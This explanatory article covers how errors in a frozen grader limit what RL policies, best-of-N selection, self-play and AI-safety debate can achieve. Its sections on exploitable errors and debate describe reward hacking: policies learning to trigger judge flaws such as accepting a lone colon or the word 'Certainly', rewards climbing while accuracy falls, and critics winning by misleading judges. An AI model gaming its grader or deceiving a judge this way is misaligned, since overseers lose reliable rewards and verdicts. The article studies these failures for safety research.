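# How a fixed grader limits policies trained in self-play and debate

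## How a policy is trained against a fixed grader

In reinforcement learning, a system makes attempts, each attempt receives a score called a reward, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models use this method late in a model's development, once the model can already write fluently and answer questions. Researchers call the model being trained the policy because, mathematically, it is a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. The grader is whatever turns an answer into a reward, such as a program that compares the answer with an answer key or a second language model that judges it.

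The grader usually stays fixed, or "frozen", while the policy changes. Graders make mistakes, and a policy that makes many attempts has many chances to find them. The reward can then keep climbing while true accuracy, the share of answers that are correct by a check the training never uses, stops rising or even falls. The ceiling is the highest true accuracy that training against a given grader reaches. It matters a good deal for debate, an AI safety proposal in which two copies of a model argue in front of a judge, because the training pushes both players to persuade the judge.

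### The training loop

In each training step, the policy produces several answers to each question in a batch. The answers differ because the model picks its words partly at random. The grader gives each answer a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the better-rewarded answers more probable and the others less probable. The process then repeats with the next batch.

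Suppose the question asks for the sum of the prime numbers below 20. The sum is 77, but anyone who counts 1 as a prime gets 78. The policy answers 77 once and 78 three times, and a correct grader hands out rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method behind most open reasoning models, turns each reward into an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

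The average reward here is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the answer 77 gets an advantage of +1.73, each 78 gets −0.58, and the update favours 77. If the grader makes the same mistake as the policy, accepting 78 and rejecting 77, each 78 gets +0.58 and the 77 gets −1.73, so the update trains the policy towards the wrong answer. If all four answers earn the same reward, the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the question.

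The GRPO formula has no term for whether an answer is actually correct. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, concludes that GRPO therefore amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including wrong answers.

### Where the reward comes from

The older source of reward is a reward model, a language model retrained to output a number instead of text. People compare answers to the same prompt, and developers train the reward model to give the preferred answer a higher number. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) points out that the preferred answer is often incorrect. People only preferred it to the other answers they were shown, and all of them may have been wrong.

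A language-model judge needs no such fitting. Developers give an existing model the question, the answer and some instructions, and use its verdict as the reward. Brown-Cohen and Kenton give practical reasons for this approach in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a Google DeepMind post for general readers. Much of what people want from a model is "fuzzy". For example, they want code to be maintainable as well as pass its tests, and no program measures maintainability. Human graders are too slow when a single attempt at a task can run to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

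When the correct answer is known, a program can do the grading. It extracts the final answer and compares it with a key, or runs the submitted code against a set of tests. Both methods can make mistakes. A checker that compares strings of characters may reject "0.5" if the key lists "1/2", though the two are equal. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the reference answer. Code tests tend to make the opposite mistake and accept wrong answers. On 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, an automated attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but still passed the tests.

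Developers also have to decide beforehand what "correct" means. Most experiments on this subject count an answer as correct if its final result is right. A developer who cares about valid reasoning would also have to count it as a grading error when the grader accepts a lucky guess.

### Self-play, and why Go is the easy case

In self-play, copies of one model play the roles of a game or produce each other's training data. A famous success is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that it started from random play, knowing only the rules, and within 24 hours played chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go at a superhuman level. It beat the strongest conventional programs of the day. Its learning was specific to each game, however, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that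 a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well. Self-play is appealing partly because the difficulty adjusts itself. A beginner plays against a beginner, and as one side improves, the other faces a harder task.

These games are zero-sum, since one player's gain is the other's loss. Shifting the payoffs so that they always add up to another fixed total, such as 1, makes the game constant-sum and does not change the best strategies.

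The rules of Go are also a fixed grader. This is not a problem, because the rules define winning and so always identify the winner correctly. A program that wins more games against the same opponents is therefore playing better Go.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) uses Go as a model for debate between AI systems. A novice cannot tell whether a move by AlphaZero is good, but a second copy can show a countermove, the first can answer it, and so on until the game ends and the novice can count the score. The paper proposes the same approach for questions in plain language. Two models argue, each pointing out flaws in the other's case, until the dispute comes down to something a person can judge. The paper describes AlphaZero as a debate in which the rules of Go act as the judge.

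A debate judge's verdict is only an estimate of the truth, whereas the score in Go defines the winner. Irving and colleagues worried from the start that human judges might believe what they wanted to hear. Their hope for debate rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they treat as an empirical question.

### One debate, step by step

In the 2018 version both players state an answer and then take turns. Much of the recent training work uses a lopsided form, with a proposer who answers and a critic who earns reward when the judge rejects the answer. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the paper behind the Google DeepMind post, call the two players Alice and Bob. With the question about primes, a debate under their rules might go like this:

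1. **Proposal.** Alice lists the primes, includes 1 among them, and answers 78.
2. **Critique.** Bob sees the question and Alice's solution, and objects that 1 is not a prime.
3. **Rebuttal (optional).** Alice replies that some older textbooks did count 1.
4. **Verdict.** The judge, a separate and weaker model that never changes, reads the exchange and decides whether Alice's final answer is correct.

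Kenton and colleagues sample the verdict eight times and average the votes, which gives a smoother reward than a single yes or no. If Alice gets two of the eight votes, her reward r is 0.25 and Bob's is 1 − r, or 0.75. A rebuttal earns the same reward as the proposal it defends. Theoretical work uses the same form of payoff. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), one player receives the probability that the judge accepts, and the other receives one minus that probability.

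Alice and Bob are a single policy given two sets of instructions, and training in either role updates the same model. Each player can reason privately before writing, and the judge sees only the visible text. After training, developers keep Alice's opening answer and discard the rest of the game. Brown-Cohen and Kenton therefore compare Bob to a defence attorney who argues as hard as he can whatever the facts. They say the scheme can still work if Bob lies, as long as Alice's first answers are correct.

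### Kinds of grading error

A false positive is a wrong answer that the grader accepts, such as 78 in the debate above. A false negative is a correct answer that it rejects, such as "seventy-seven" from a checker that recognises only digits. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers accepted, and the false negative rate is the share of correct answers rejected.

Two graders with identical error rates can affect training very differently, depending on whether their errors follow a pattern. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. For example, a grader that flips one verdict in five at random makes this kind of error. The policy can't make random errors more or less likely by changing its wording, so the error rates stay the same throughout training. A systematic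 error depends on other features of the question or the response, so it recurs when those features do. Egashira and colleagues deliberately built several graders with systematic errors, including one that rejects correct answers if they are in English and one that accepts anything containing the word "Certainly". The rates of systematic errors can change during training because the policy may learn to trigger or avoid them.

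An exploitable error is a systematic false positive that the policy can learn to trigger. Gupta and Joshi add that the policy must produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. One mathematics checker in their survey accepts answers that are off by one whenever the reference answer is 10,000 or more. This error is systematic but of little use to a policy, which would still have to get within one of the right answer. By contrast, some language-model judges approve a response consisting only of a colon, which any policy can produce.

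An early experiment by Irving and colleagues shows how an adversary finds the judge's errors that it can exploit. The judge had to recognise a handwritten digit from six visible pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, its mistakes were spread fairly widely over the ten digits. When a dishonest player chose some of the pixels to support a false label, the successful lies were concentrated on 8 and 9, because a 5 can pass for an 8 and a 4 for a 9.

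Reward hacking occurs when a policy's reward rises while its true accuracy stalls or falls. In *Cooper* (2025), for example, a policy trained against a frozen reward model suddenly began receiving rewards near the maximum of 1.0 around step 120, while its accuracy on a standard set of mathematics problems dropped from 58% to below 52%.

### How hard the policy pushes

Grading errors do more damage the harder the policy optimises against the grader. One of two common ways researchers vary this optimisation pressure is best-of-N sampling, which leaves the model unchanged, draws N answers and keeps the one the grader scores highest. If four answers score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, it keeps the one that scored 0.7, whether or not it is correct. This takes little compute and previews what optimisation against the grader will favour, but it can select only among answers the model already produces.

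Reinforcement learning changes the model itself and can move it much further from where it began. This movement is usually measured by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two versions of a model give to the same outputs and is zero when the versions are identical. It is the sum, over all outputs, of the new probability times the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old. If the starting policy splits evenly between the outputs 77 and 78 and the trained one gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37.

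Many recipes subtract a multiple of this quantity from the reward, which penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting point. The penalty limits how far the policy can exploit the grader's mistakes, but also how much it can learn from the grader's correct verdicts. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent training recipes leave the penalty out.

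### Why the grader usually stays frozen

One reason to keep a grader fixed is that correcting it during training requires new evidence about which answers are right, which usually takes human labour. Irving and colleagues assumed that people could not judge every debate, and suggested training a model to predict human verdicts.

Keeping the grader fixed can also make training more stable. *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a project on language models for chemistry, fixed its grader because a shifting reward makes it unclear which behaviour earned the credit, and training may fail to converge. A fixed grader also makes the results easier to interpret, since any change in them must come from the policy.

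Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a further reason to choose a judge less capable than their policy. They expect current models to supply the reward for training their successors. The overseer would then be an older model that its developers know and have some grounds to trust, but it would be weaker than the model it grades.

Not everyone accepts a fixed grader. *Cooper* updated its reward model alongside the policy, and in that run the rewards stayed near 0.5 while accuracy reached 58.05%. *EvoRS* (2026) argues more generally that a reward system cannot be fixed before training, because each update to the policy changes the answers the system has to grade. This argument is persuasive where fresh evidence of correctness is available, but it is less clear what would correct the judge on fuzzy tasks, which are the tasks developers want judges for. Similarly, Irving and colleagues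 refused to train the judge and debaters together because doing so assumes access to the truth, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary. But Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong optimisation will find the flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training process prevents it.

A policy can win more games without being right more often. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small open model answer grade-school mathematics problems, judge its own answers without an answer key, and train on the verdicts. Zhou had suppressed the model's written reasoning to keep its accuracy low, which left many wrong answers for the judge to accept. Over two rounds of training, the share of answers that passed the judge rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct went from 21% to 20%.

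## How much accuracy a grader's errors allow, in theory

A grader's mistakes can limit accuracy, as they did in Zhou's experiment. The simplest way to see by how much is to leave out the opponent and, at first, the training. One policy answers one question repeatedly until the grader accepts an answer. The outcome depends on the chance p that an answer is correct, the true positive rate τ (the share of correct answers the grader accepts) and the false positive rate f (the share of incorrect answers it accepts).

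### Sampling until the grader accepts

Suppose that p = 0.2, τ = 0.9 and f = 0.10. Out of 1,000 answers, 200 are correct, and the grader accepts 180 of these. It also accepts 80 of the 800 wrong ones. An accepted answer is therefore correct with probability 180/260, or 0.69. In general:

accuracy after acceptance = τp / (τp + f(1 − p))

More sampling does not raise this figure, because every accepted answer comes from the same mixture. A better grader does raise it, since with f = 0.01 the grader accepts only 8 wrong answers along with the 180 correct ones, and accuracy is 0.96.

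The formula is simpler in odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Acceptance multiplies the odds by τ/f. The policy here starts with odds of 0.25. With τ = 0.9, acceptance multiplies them by 9 if f = 0.10 and by 90 if f = 0.01. Because τ cannot exceed 1, most of the possible improvement comes from lowering f. If f is zero, every accepted answer is correct and false negatives only cause delay.

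In practice the number of attempts N is limited. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a system that picks at random among the accepted answers and fails if there are none. Writing s for the chance that the grader accepts any one answer, which is τp + f(1 − p), the chance of success is:

(τp / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

In the example with f = 0.10, ten attempts give an accuracy of 0.66, close to the limit of 0.69, even though at least one of the ten answers is correct 89% of the time. Real models show the same gap between producing a correct answer and selecting it. Iyengar reports that, with enough attempts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 98% of problems at least once on the MATH benchmark of competition problems, while the accuracy of submitting its most common answer stayed near 43%.

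A grader's errors can prevent a weak model from matching a strong one, however many attempts the weak model makes. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed this on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, using its standard tests as the grader and a much larger set of tests as the truth. Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed the standard tests, so for some of them no number of attempts could match a single attempt by GPT-4o. If submitting a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared, even if computation was free.

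They also found that false positives became more common as the number of attempts grew. This happens because questions differ in difficulty, even though the attempts are independent. Easy questions get an accepted answer within the first few attempts, so later attempts mostly add answers to hard questions, where the limit is lower. With τ = 0.9 and f = 0.10, the limit is 97% on a question the policy gets right 80% of the time and 8% on one it gets right 1% of the time. The limit for a whole benchmark is therefore an average of the limits for each question, and putting the average p into the formula gives the wrong number.

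### Grading the same answer again

Grading each answer several times and taking the majority verdict raises the limit if the grader's errors are random. With three verdicts, τ = 0.9 and f = 0.10 become 0.972 and 0.028, which raises the limit from 69% to 90%. If the grader makes the same error every time it grades a particular answer, the second and third verdicts repeat the first, and the limit doesn't change.

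Language-model judges fall in between. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500, a subset of MATH, fooled at least six of eight judges. With errors like these, a majority vote can even lower the ceiling. Suppose that a judge accepts each correct answer 90% of the time, and that 15% of wrong answers each fool it 80% of the time while the rest never do. A single verdict then has a false positive rate of 12%. The majority of a very large number of verdicts accepts every correct answer, but also every wrong answer in that 15%. With p = 0.2, taking the majority lowers the ceiling from 65% to 62.5%.

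Iyengar proves that voting lowers the ceiling if and only if it increases f by a larger factor than τ. Real judges met this condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

### Training on the verdicts

A policy trained on the grader's verdicts may or may not run into the same ceiling. Take the common objective with a KL penalty, where π₀ is the starting policy, π is the trained one and β sets the strength of the penalty:

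average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

This problem has an exact solution. Let π* be the policy that gives each answer y a probability proportional to π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β), where r(y) is the answer's reward, and let Z be the sum of these products over all answers. A little algebra turns the objective into:

β × ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best choice is π = π*. Ideal training therefore multiplies the probability of every answer by exp(r/β) and then rescales so that the probabilities add to 1.

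Suppose first that the grader always gives the same answer the same verdict, so its errors are tied to particular answers. Each accepted answer has a reward of 1, which multiplies its weight by exp(1/β), while the weights of rejected answers stay the same. As β shrinks towards zero, the rejected answers' share also tends to zero. The accepted answers keep their original proportions of 180 correct to 80 incorrect because their weights are all multiplied by the same factor. Accuracy therefore tends to 69%, the same limit as for sampling until acceptance. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove this equivalence in *ROC-n-reroll* for any grader that accepts answers scoring above a threshold.

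Now suppose the grader makes its errors independently each time it grades an answer. The objective then depends only on each answer's average reward, which is τ for correct answers and f for wrong ones. Training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(τ/β) / exp(f/β) = exp(J/β), where J = τ − f is known in statistics as Youden's index. J is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for one that guesses, and negative for one that rewards wrong answers more than correct ones. If J is positive, the factor grows without limit as β approaches 0, and accuracy tends to 100%.

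For p = 0.2, τ = 0.9 and f = 0.10, the two kinds of error give these accuracies:

| Penalty strength β | Errors that belong to particular answers | Errors redrawn at each grading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 36% |
| 0.2 | 68% | 93% |
| 0.1 | 69% | 99.9% |
| approaching 0 | 69% | 100% |

The difference comes from how often the grader sees an answer. One-shot selection grades each answer once, so a wrong answer can be selected if the grader accepts it by mistake. In training, the grader sees the same wrong answer in many batches and rewards it about one time in ten, so it still earns far less than a correct answer, which is rewarded nine times in ten. Random errors therefore cap the accuracy of one-shot selection but mostly just slow training down. The difference is largest with a poor grader. With τ = 0.9 and f = 0.8, sampling until acceptance raises accuracy only from 20% to 22%, while training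 could in principle still reach 100%.

The argument assumes that answers recur, or that the policy generalises from one answer to similar ones. It also assumes that the grader grades afresh each time. If a developer stores a random verdict and reuses it throughout training, any error in it has the same effect as an error the grader would make every time it graded that answer.

### Youden's J and the speed of learning

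The KL solution describes where ideal training ends but not how the policy gets there. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived the path for GRPO with random errors. They used a mean-field approximation, which replaces the luck of each batch with its average effect. If there is one kind of correct answer and one kind of wrong answer, accuracy changes at the rate:

dp/dt = η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

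Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The average reward is f + J × p. The f cancels in GRPO's advantages, and the average advantage of correct answers is J/σ higher than that of wrong answers.

Everything in the equation except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether accuracy rises or falls. If J is above zero, accuracy climbs towards 100%. If J is exactly zero, accuracy drifts in no particular direction, and if J is below zero, it falls towards zero. Errors that leave J positive change how fast the policy learns but not the accuracy it approaches. Rad and colleagues estimate that training with J = 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect grader. The exception is a policy that never produces a correct answer, which stays at p = 0 with any grader because there is nothing to reinforce.

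Policies can learn at different speeds from two graders with the same J, because σ differs. For example, a grader that rejects 70% of correct answers but never accepts a wrong one has J = 0.3, and so does a grader that accepts every correct answer and 70% of wrong ones. For a policy that is right 13% of the time, the equation predicts learning about 2.3 times as fast with the first grader, because its rewards vary less. An experiment by Rad and colleagues is consistent with this. Their small coding model started at about 13% accuracy and reached 16.0% when the grader's errors were false negatives, compared with 14.6% when they were false positives. Close to perfect accuracy, the theory predicts faster learning with a grader that makes no false negatives. The remaining error then shrinks in proportion to 1/t², compared with 1/t if there are some false negatives.

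Those runs lasted 1,410 steps, and by then the same model had reached 20.8% with a perfect grader. Rad and colleagues say that all the runs would eventually reach the same level. The curves are consistent with that, but the runs were too short to show it. For a developer with a fixed budget, it matters little whether grader errors slow learning or lower the final level, since slower learning also means a worse model when the money runs out.

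A KL penalty has a more lasting effect, because accuracy settles where the penalty balances the reward. Rad and colleagues show that each penalty has exactly one such balance point, and that accuracy there is higher than the starting policy's only if J is positive. The factor exp(J/β) gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. With β = 0.2 and a starting accuracy of 20%, accuracy ends at 97% for J = 1, 93% for J = 0.8 and 53% for J = 0.3. Longer training would not close these gaps. Gupta and Joshi use the KL penalty and the fixed budget to explain why random errors did serious damage in some experiments and almost none in others. This does not explain every result they cite. In one run, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of the rewards flipped, although J = 0.4 should only have slowed learning.

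*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) sets a strict limit on how far the policy may move, and compares selection by an imperfect grader with the best policy allowed under that limit. While the limit is tight, loosening it widens the gap between the two, because the best allowed policy improves faster than selection by the imperfect grader does. Loosening it further may narrow the gap if the grader is accurate enough, and after that the gap levels off. For sampling until acceptance, with the numbers used above, it levels off at 31 percentage points, the difference between 69% and 100%.

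### When the grader gives a score

Many graders produce a score, and the developer sets the threshold an answer must reach to be accepted. Raising the threshold lowers both τ and f. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots τ against f for every threshold, starting from the origin, where the grader accepts nothing and both rates are zero.

Since acceptance multiplies the odds by τ/f, what matters under a very strict threshold is the ratio of two tiny numbers. This ratio is the slope of the ROC curve where it leaves the corner. Dorner and colleagues prove that best-of-N, which has no threshold, converges to the same limit as N grows:

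limiting accuracy = slope × p / (slope × p + 1 − p)

A slope of 9 gives 69% again when p = 0.2. If a certain share of correct answers score higher than every wrong answer, the limit is 100%.

This makes it hard to judge a scored grader by its usual summary, the area under the ROC curve. The area is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer outscores a randomly chosen wrong one. Together with p, it determines the accuracy of best-of-2. An area of 0.9, for instance, raises accuracy from 20% to 33%. But the area barely constrains the slope in the corner, which determines accuracy when N is large. Dorner and colleagues show that results at small N are in general compatible with any eventual accuracy, including 0% and 100%. In their experiments with a small Qwen3 model answering grade-school mathematics questions, a 4-billion-parameter grader and a 32-billion-parameter grader did equally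 well with few samples, but a clear gap opened with more.

Iyengar states the same limit more practically. If a grader's scores come in steps, the accuracy of best-of-N converges to the share of top-scoring answers that are correct. Kenton and colleagues average eight votes from their debate judge, so under heavy selection by such a judge, accuracy would eventually depend only on how often the judge is right when all eight votes agree.

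More selection can also make things worse. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Assume that both kinds of answer have bell-shaped score distributions, with a higher average for correct answers but a wider spread for wrong ones. At small N the averages dominate and accuracy improves. At large N the extremes dominate, and accuracy falls towards zero. The wrong answers catch up at roughly:

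N = exp( (difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in spreads)²) )

By the formula, the highest scores of the two groups are equal at about 7 samples if the averages differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, and at about 3,000 if the standard deviations differ by only 0.25. Accuracy can peak much sooner. With standard deviations of 1 and 1.25 and p = 0.2, it peaks after a few dozen samples. The slope of the ROC curve in the corner is zero. Dorner and colleagues prove that more sampling can reduce accuracy only if part of the curve is convex, so that a stricter threshold makes the accepted answers less reliable.

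Dorner and colleagues tentatively suggest that the corner slope may also limit reinforcement learning, since ideal training with a weak KL penalty gives the same result as sampling until acceptance. This assumes that the starting policy's ROC curve still applies.

### Errors the policy learns to trigger

That condition often fails. The false positive rate is an average over the wrong answers that the policy produces, so it can change even though the grader is frozen. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader without reference answers whose false positive rate rose from 0.32 to 0.83 as the model it graded became stronger. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments with deliberately planted errors, training drove the rate close to 1.

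A small addition to the earlier example shows how much this can matter. The grader makes random errors as before, with τ = 0.9 and f = 0.10, but it also always accepts a lone colon. The starting policy writes a lone colon once in a million answers, so an ordinary audit of the grader would not reveal this error. But the average reward is 1 for a colon and 0.9 for a correct answer. According to the KL solution, accuracy is 99.9% at β = 0.02, 90% at β = 0.01 and below 0.1% at β = 0.005. At β = 0.005, almost every wrong answer is a colon, so f is close to 1 and J has fallen from 0.8 to −0.1.

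Real training might never get that far, because the policy has to produce the colon by chance often enough for training to reinforce it. The KL solution assumes that training finds the optimum. The mean-field equation could in principle take a changing J as an input, as Rad and colleagues point out, but it does not predict how J will change. Gupta and Joshi call the lack of a comparable theory for exploitable errors the largest open problem in the field.

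*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) gives a partial theory for a fixed grader that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check supplies the reward.) If the grader in the earlier question about primes accepts both 77 and 78, any mixture of the two earns full reward. The KL solution keeps them in their original proportions, but ordinary training adjusts parameters that affect many answers at once, so the proportions can drift either way. The 69% in the earlier example is therefore a benchmark for a trained policy, not a strict bound.

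Moya and colleagues derive the condition under which the mixture drifts towards errors. Let q be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Let h, g and n be the gradients for accepted wrong answers, correct answers and rejected answers, meaning the parameter changes that would most quickly make each group more probable. Then q grows when:

(h − g) · (g − n) + q × |h − g|² > 0

The second term is never negative, and it grows with q if the gradients stay the same, so accepted errors tend to reinforce themselves. The first term is positive when an update that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct answers. This could happen if a confident tone makes correct answers more likely to be accepted and raises the chance even more for wrong ones. If the first term is negative enough, q falls and training does better than the starting policy's proportions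 would suggest.

When q grows, accuracy falls only if the shift towards errors outweighs the gain from the policy producing more accepted answers overall. This condition applies to a single moment in training, because the gradients change with every update. It can explain why accuracy is falling at that moment but cannot predict the highest accuracy a run will reach.

Moya and colleagues also prove that a developer cannot detect the problem from the training record alone, however complete it is. The grader would give the same rewards if every answer it accepted were correct, so training would produce the same record. Any test based on that record would therefore indicate a problem just as often when there was none.

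## What an erring judge does to the outcome of a game

A developer cannot tell from the training record which accepted answers are wrong, so they need other evidence. In a debate, some of it could come from the critic, which has an incentive to look for mistakes. How much this helps depends on how reading a critique changes the judge's verdicts.

### Adding a critic

Let J(a, c) be the chance that the judge accepts answer a after reading critique c. The proposer wants this chance to be high and the critic wants it to be low. The critic sees the answer before responding, so the proposer's best result against a perfect critic is:

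max over a of ( min over c of J(a, c) )

Each answer gets the score it would have after the most damaging critique, and the proposer picks the highest-scoring answer.

As an invented example, take the question about the sum of the primes below 20, and a judge that wrongly believes all primes are odd. The proposer can give the correct answer or one of two wrong ones:

| Answer | Judge alone | After the strongest sound critique | After a misleading critique |
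|---|---|---|---|
| 77 (correct) | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 78 (counts 1 as a prime) | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 75 (leaves out 2) | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.10 |

Without a critic, the answer 78 wins. If a critic who makes only sound objections points out that 1 is not a prime, the score for 78 drops to 0.30. The same critic can object that 75 leaves out 2, but this judge doesn't believe that 2 is a prime, so 75 keeps its score of 0.75 and narrowly beats the correct answer, 77, which scores 0.70.

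The rules allow the critic to raise unsound objections, and trained critics sometimes win by misleading the judge. Suppose the critic finds an argument that lowers all three scores to 0.10. The three answers then earn the same average reward, so training doesn't favor the correct one. If the rewards differ slightly by chance, GRPO divides by their small standard deviation and turns the noise into updates in random directions.

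A critic can correct the judge's errors by exposing them, but the errors no critic can expose remain, and a critic can also lead the judge to reject correct answers. The correct answer wins only if every wrong answer has some critique that pushes its score below the lowest score any critique can give the correct one. The judge's accuracy on typical transcripts does not determine whether this condition holds. A judge could be right about 99% of them and still pick the wrong winner, because the players look for the other 1%.

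Random errors do much less harm here than systematic ones, which can change the winner. If the judge flips a share e of its verdicts at random, J becomes e + (1 − 2e) × J. As long as e is below one half, the answers stay in the same order, and the same answer wins by a smaller margin.

In the digit experiment by Irving and colleagues, a fixed judge recognised 59.4% of digits from six random pixels. When an honest player and a liar chose the pixels instead, and the liar had to name a false label in advance, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. The judge still accepted some false 8s and 9s, which Irving and colleagues think was probably due to a rule that let players reveal only pixels belonging to the digit. The rule prevented an honest player from disproving an 8 by showing a gap where an 8 has a stroke.

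When language-model judges err, they usually accept a wrong answer rather than reject a correct one. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), wrongly accepted answers made up at least 70% of the judge's errors in 14 of 20 experimental conditions, which included debates and simpler formats. The errors split more evenly when the judge was a small 4-billion-parameter model.

### Why a steady win rate says nothing about accuracy

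In many self-play games, two copies of the same policy each give an answer and a judge picks the better one. If the judge treats both sides alike, neither copy has an advantage, so the policy's expected win rate against itself is always 50%, whether it is always right, guesses, or has learned to repeat a mistake that the judge rewards.

The proposer's win rate against a critic can settle at other values, but it measures accuracy no better. In the invented example with sound critiques, the proposer answers 75 and wins 75% of the time. If someone then teaches the judge that 2 is prime, the score for answering 75 falls to 0.20. The proposer's best answer becomes 77, which is correct but wins less often, 70% of the time. A flat win rate can also mean that both players are improving at the same pace, whether at mathematics or at misleading the judge.

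### Nash learning from human feedback

Some developers already train language models as players in a game with a learned judge. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, begin by training a preference model, which reads two answers and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person would prefer one to the other. They then keep this model fixed and look for a policy whose answers it prefers to those of any competing policy:

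π* = the policy that maximises the minimum, over all opponents π′, of P(π beats π′)

When both players use such a policy, neither can gain by switching to another. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium.

Their method can handle preferences that run in a circle. For example, suppose three equally large groups of people compare answers A, B and C. One group always prefers B to A, another A to C, and the third C to B, and each group has no preference about the other pairs. Across the population, B beats A, A beats C, and C beats B, each two times in three. No reward model can reproduce this pattern, because giving each answer a single score always puts the answers in a consistent order. The equilibrium policy gives each answer one time in three.

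The difference matters more when the groups are slightly unequal. If the group that prefers B to A shrinks a little, a policy trained on a reward model should always answer A, and if that group grows a little, it should always answer B. The equilibrium policy barely changes in either case, and Munos and colleagues argue that it therefore represents a divided population better.

The equilibrium does not correct mistaken preferences. If the preference model favours 78 over 77 and over 75, each with probability 0.6, the policy that always answers 78 beats every other policy and is the equilibrium. The opponent can't expose the error because it can only offer another answer, and the model prefers 78 to each alternative. In a debate, a critic could at least try to correct the error by explaining that 1 is not a prime.

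With a KL penalty, the equilibrium policy has much the same form as the policy from ordinary training, but with a win rate in place of the reward. In the notation used earlier, it gives each answer y a probability proportional to π₀(y) × exp(w(y)/β), where w(y) is the answer's win rate against the equilibrium policy itself. A preference model that mistakenly favors a wrong answer therefore raises that answer's probability in the same way as a reward model that scores it too highly.

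Munos and colleagues suggest that optimising preferences directly could avoid reward hacking. This could plausibly prevent problems caused by reducing preferences to a single score, but not those caused by errors in the preferences themselves. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, point out that a good average win rate can hide consistent failures on certain prompts or with certain groups of people. They change the players' objectives to account for bad outcomes as well as the average. The payoffs still come from the preference model, so this helps with uneven results but not with errors the model makes everywhere.

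### Is it harder to lie than to refute a lie?

Irving and colleagues' central assumption is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In the max–min formula, this means that every wrong answer has a critique that defeats it, and the correct answer survives any critique.

Irving and colleagues support debate with an idealised model in which a fast computer program, H, replaces the human judge. With one player, H can check any solution the player finds. With a critic, a claim wins if there is an argument x that H accepts against every reply y. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" and lets H settle harder questions. They prove that if the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, perfect play solves every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it would need an astronomical amount of time.

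A short debate can settle a long calculation, such as counting primes. Alice claims that there are 78,498 primes below one million, and says how many are in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one half is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then divides that half, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to check the additions and decide whether that number is prime. Alice's best strategy is to give the true total at the start, because then Bob has no false half to choose.

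This argument requires players with unlimited computing power and a judge that gets the last step right. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and do not expect real systems to solve all of PSPACE. They suggest that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' abilities limit the result, and that experiments would be needed to show whether people are above it. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate needs two equally capable models, one of them truthful, and that both conditions may fail in practice.

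### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested debate with human debaters and judges on physics problems. They found ways to stop several dishonest tactics. For example, if a debater shifts the meaning of an ambiguous statement, the opponent can expose the shift by cross-examining a saved copy of that debater. They had no remedy for what they call an obfuscated argument, a long argument that both debaters know contains a mistake neither can find.

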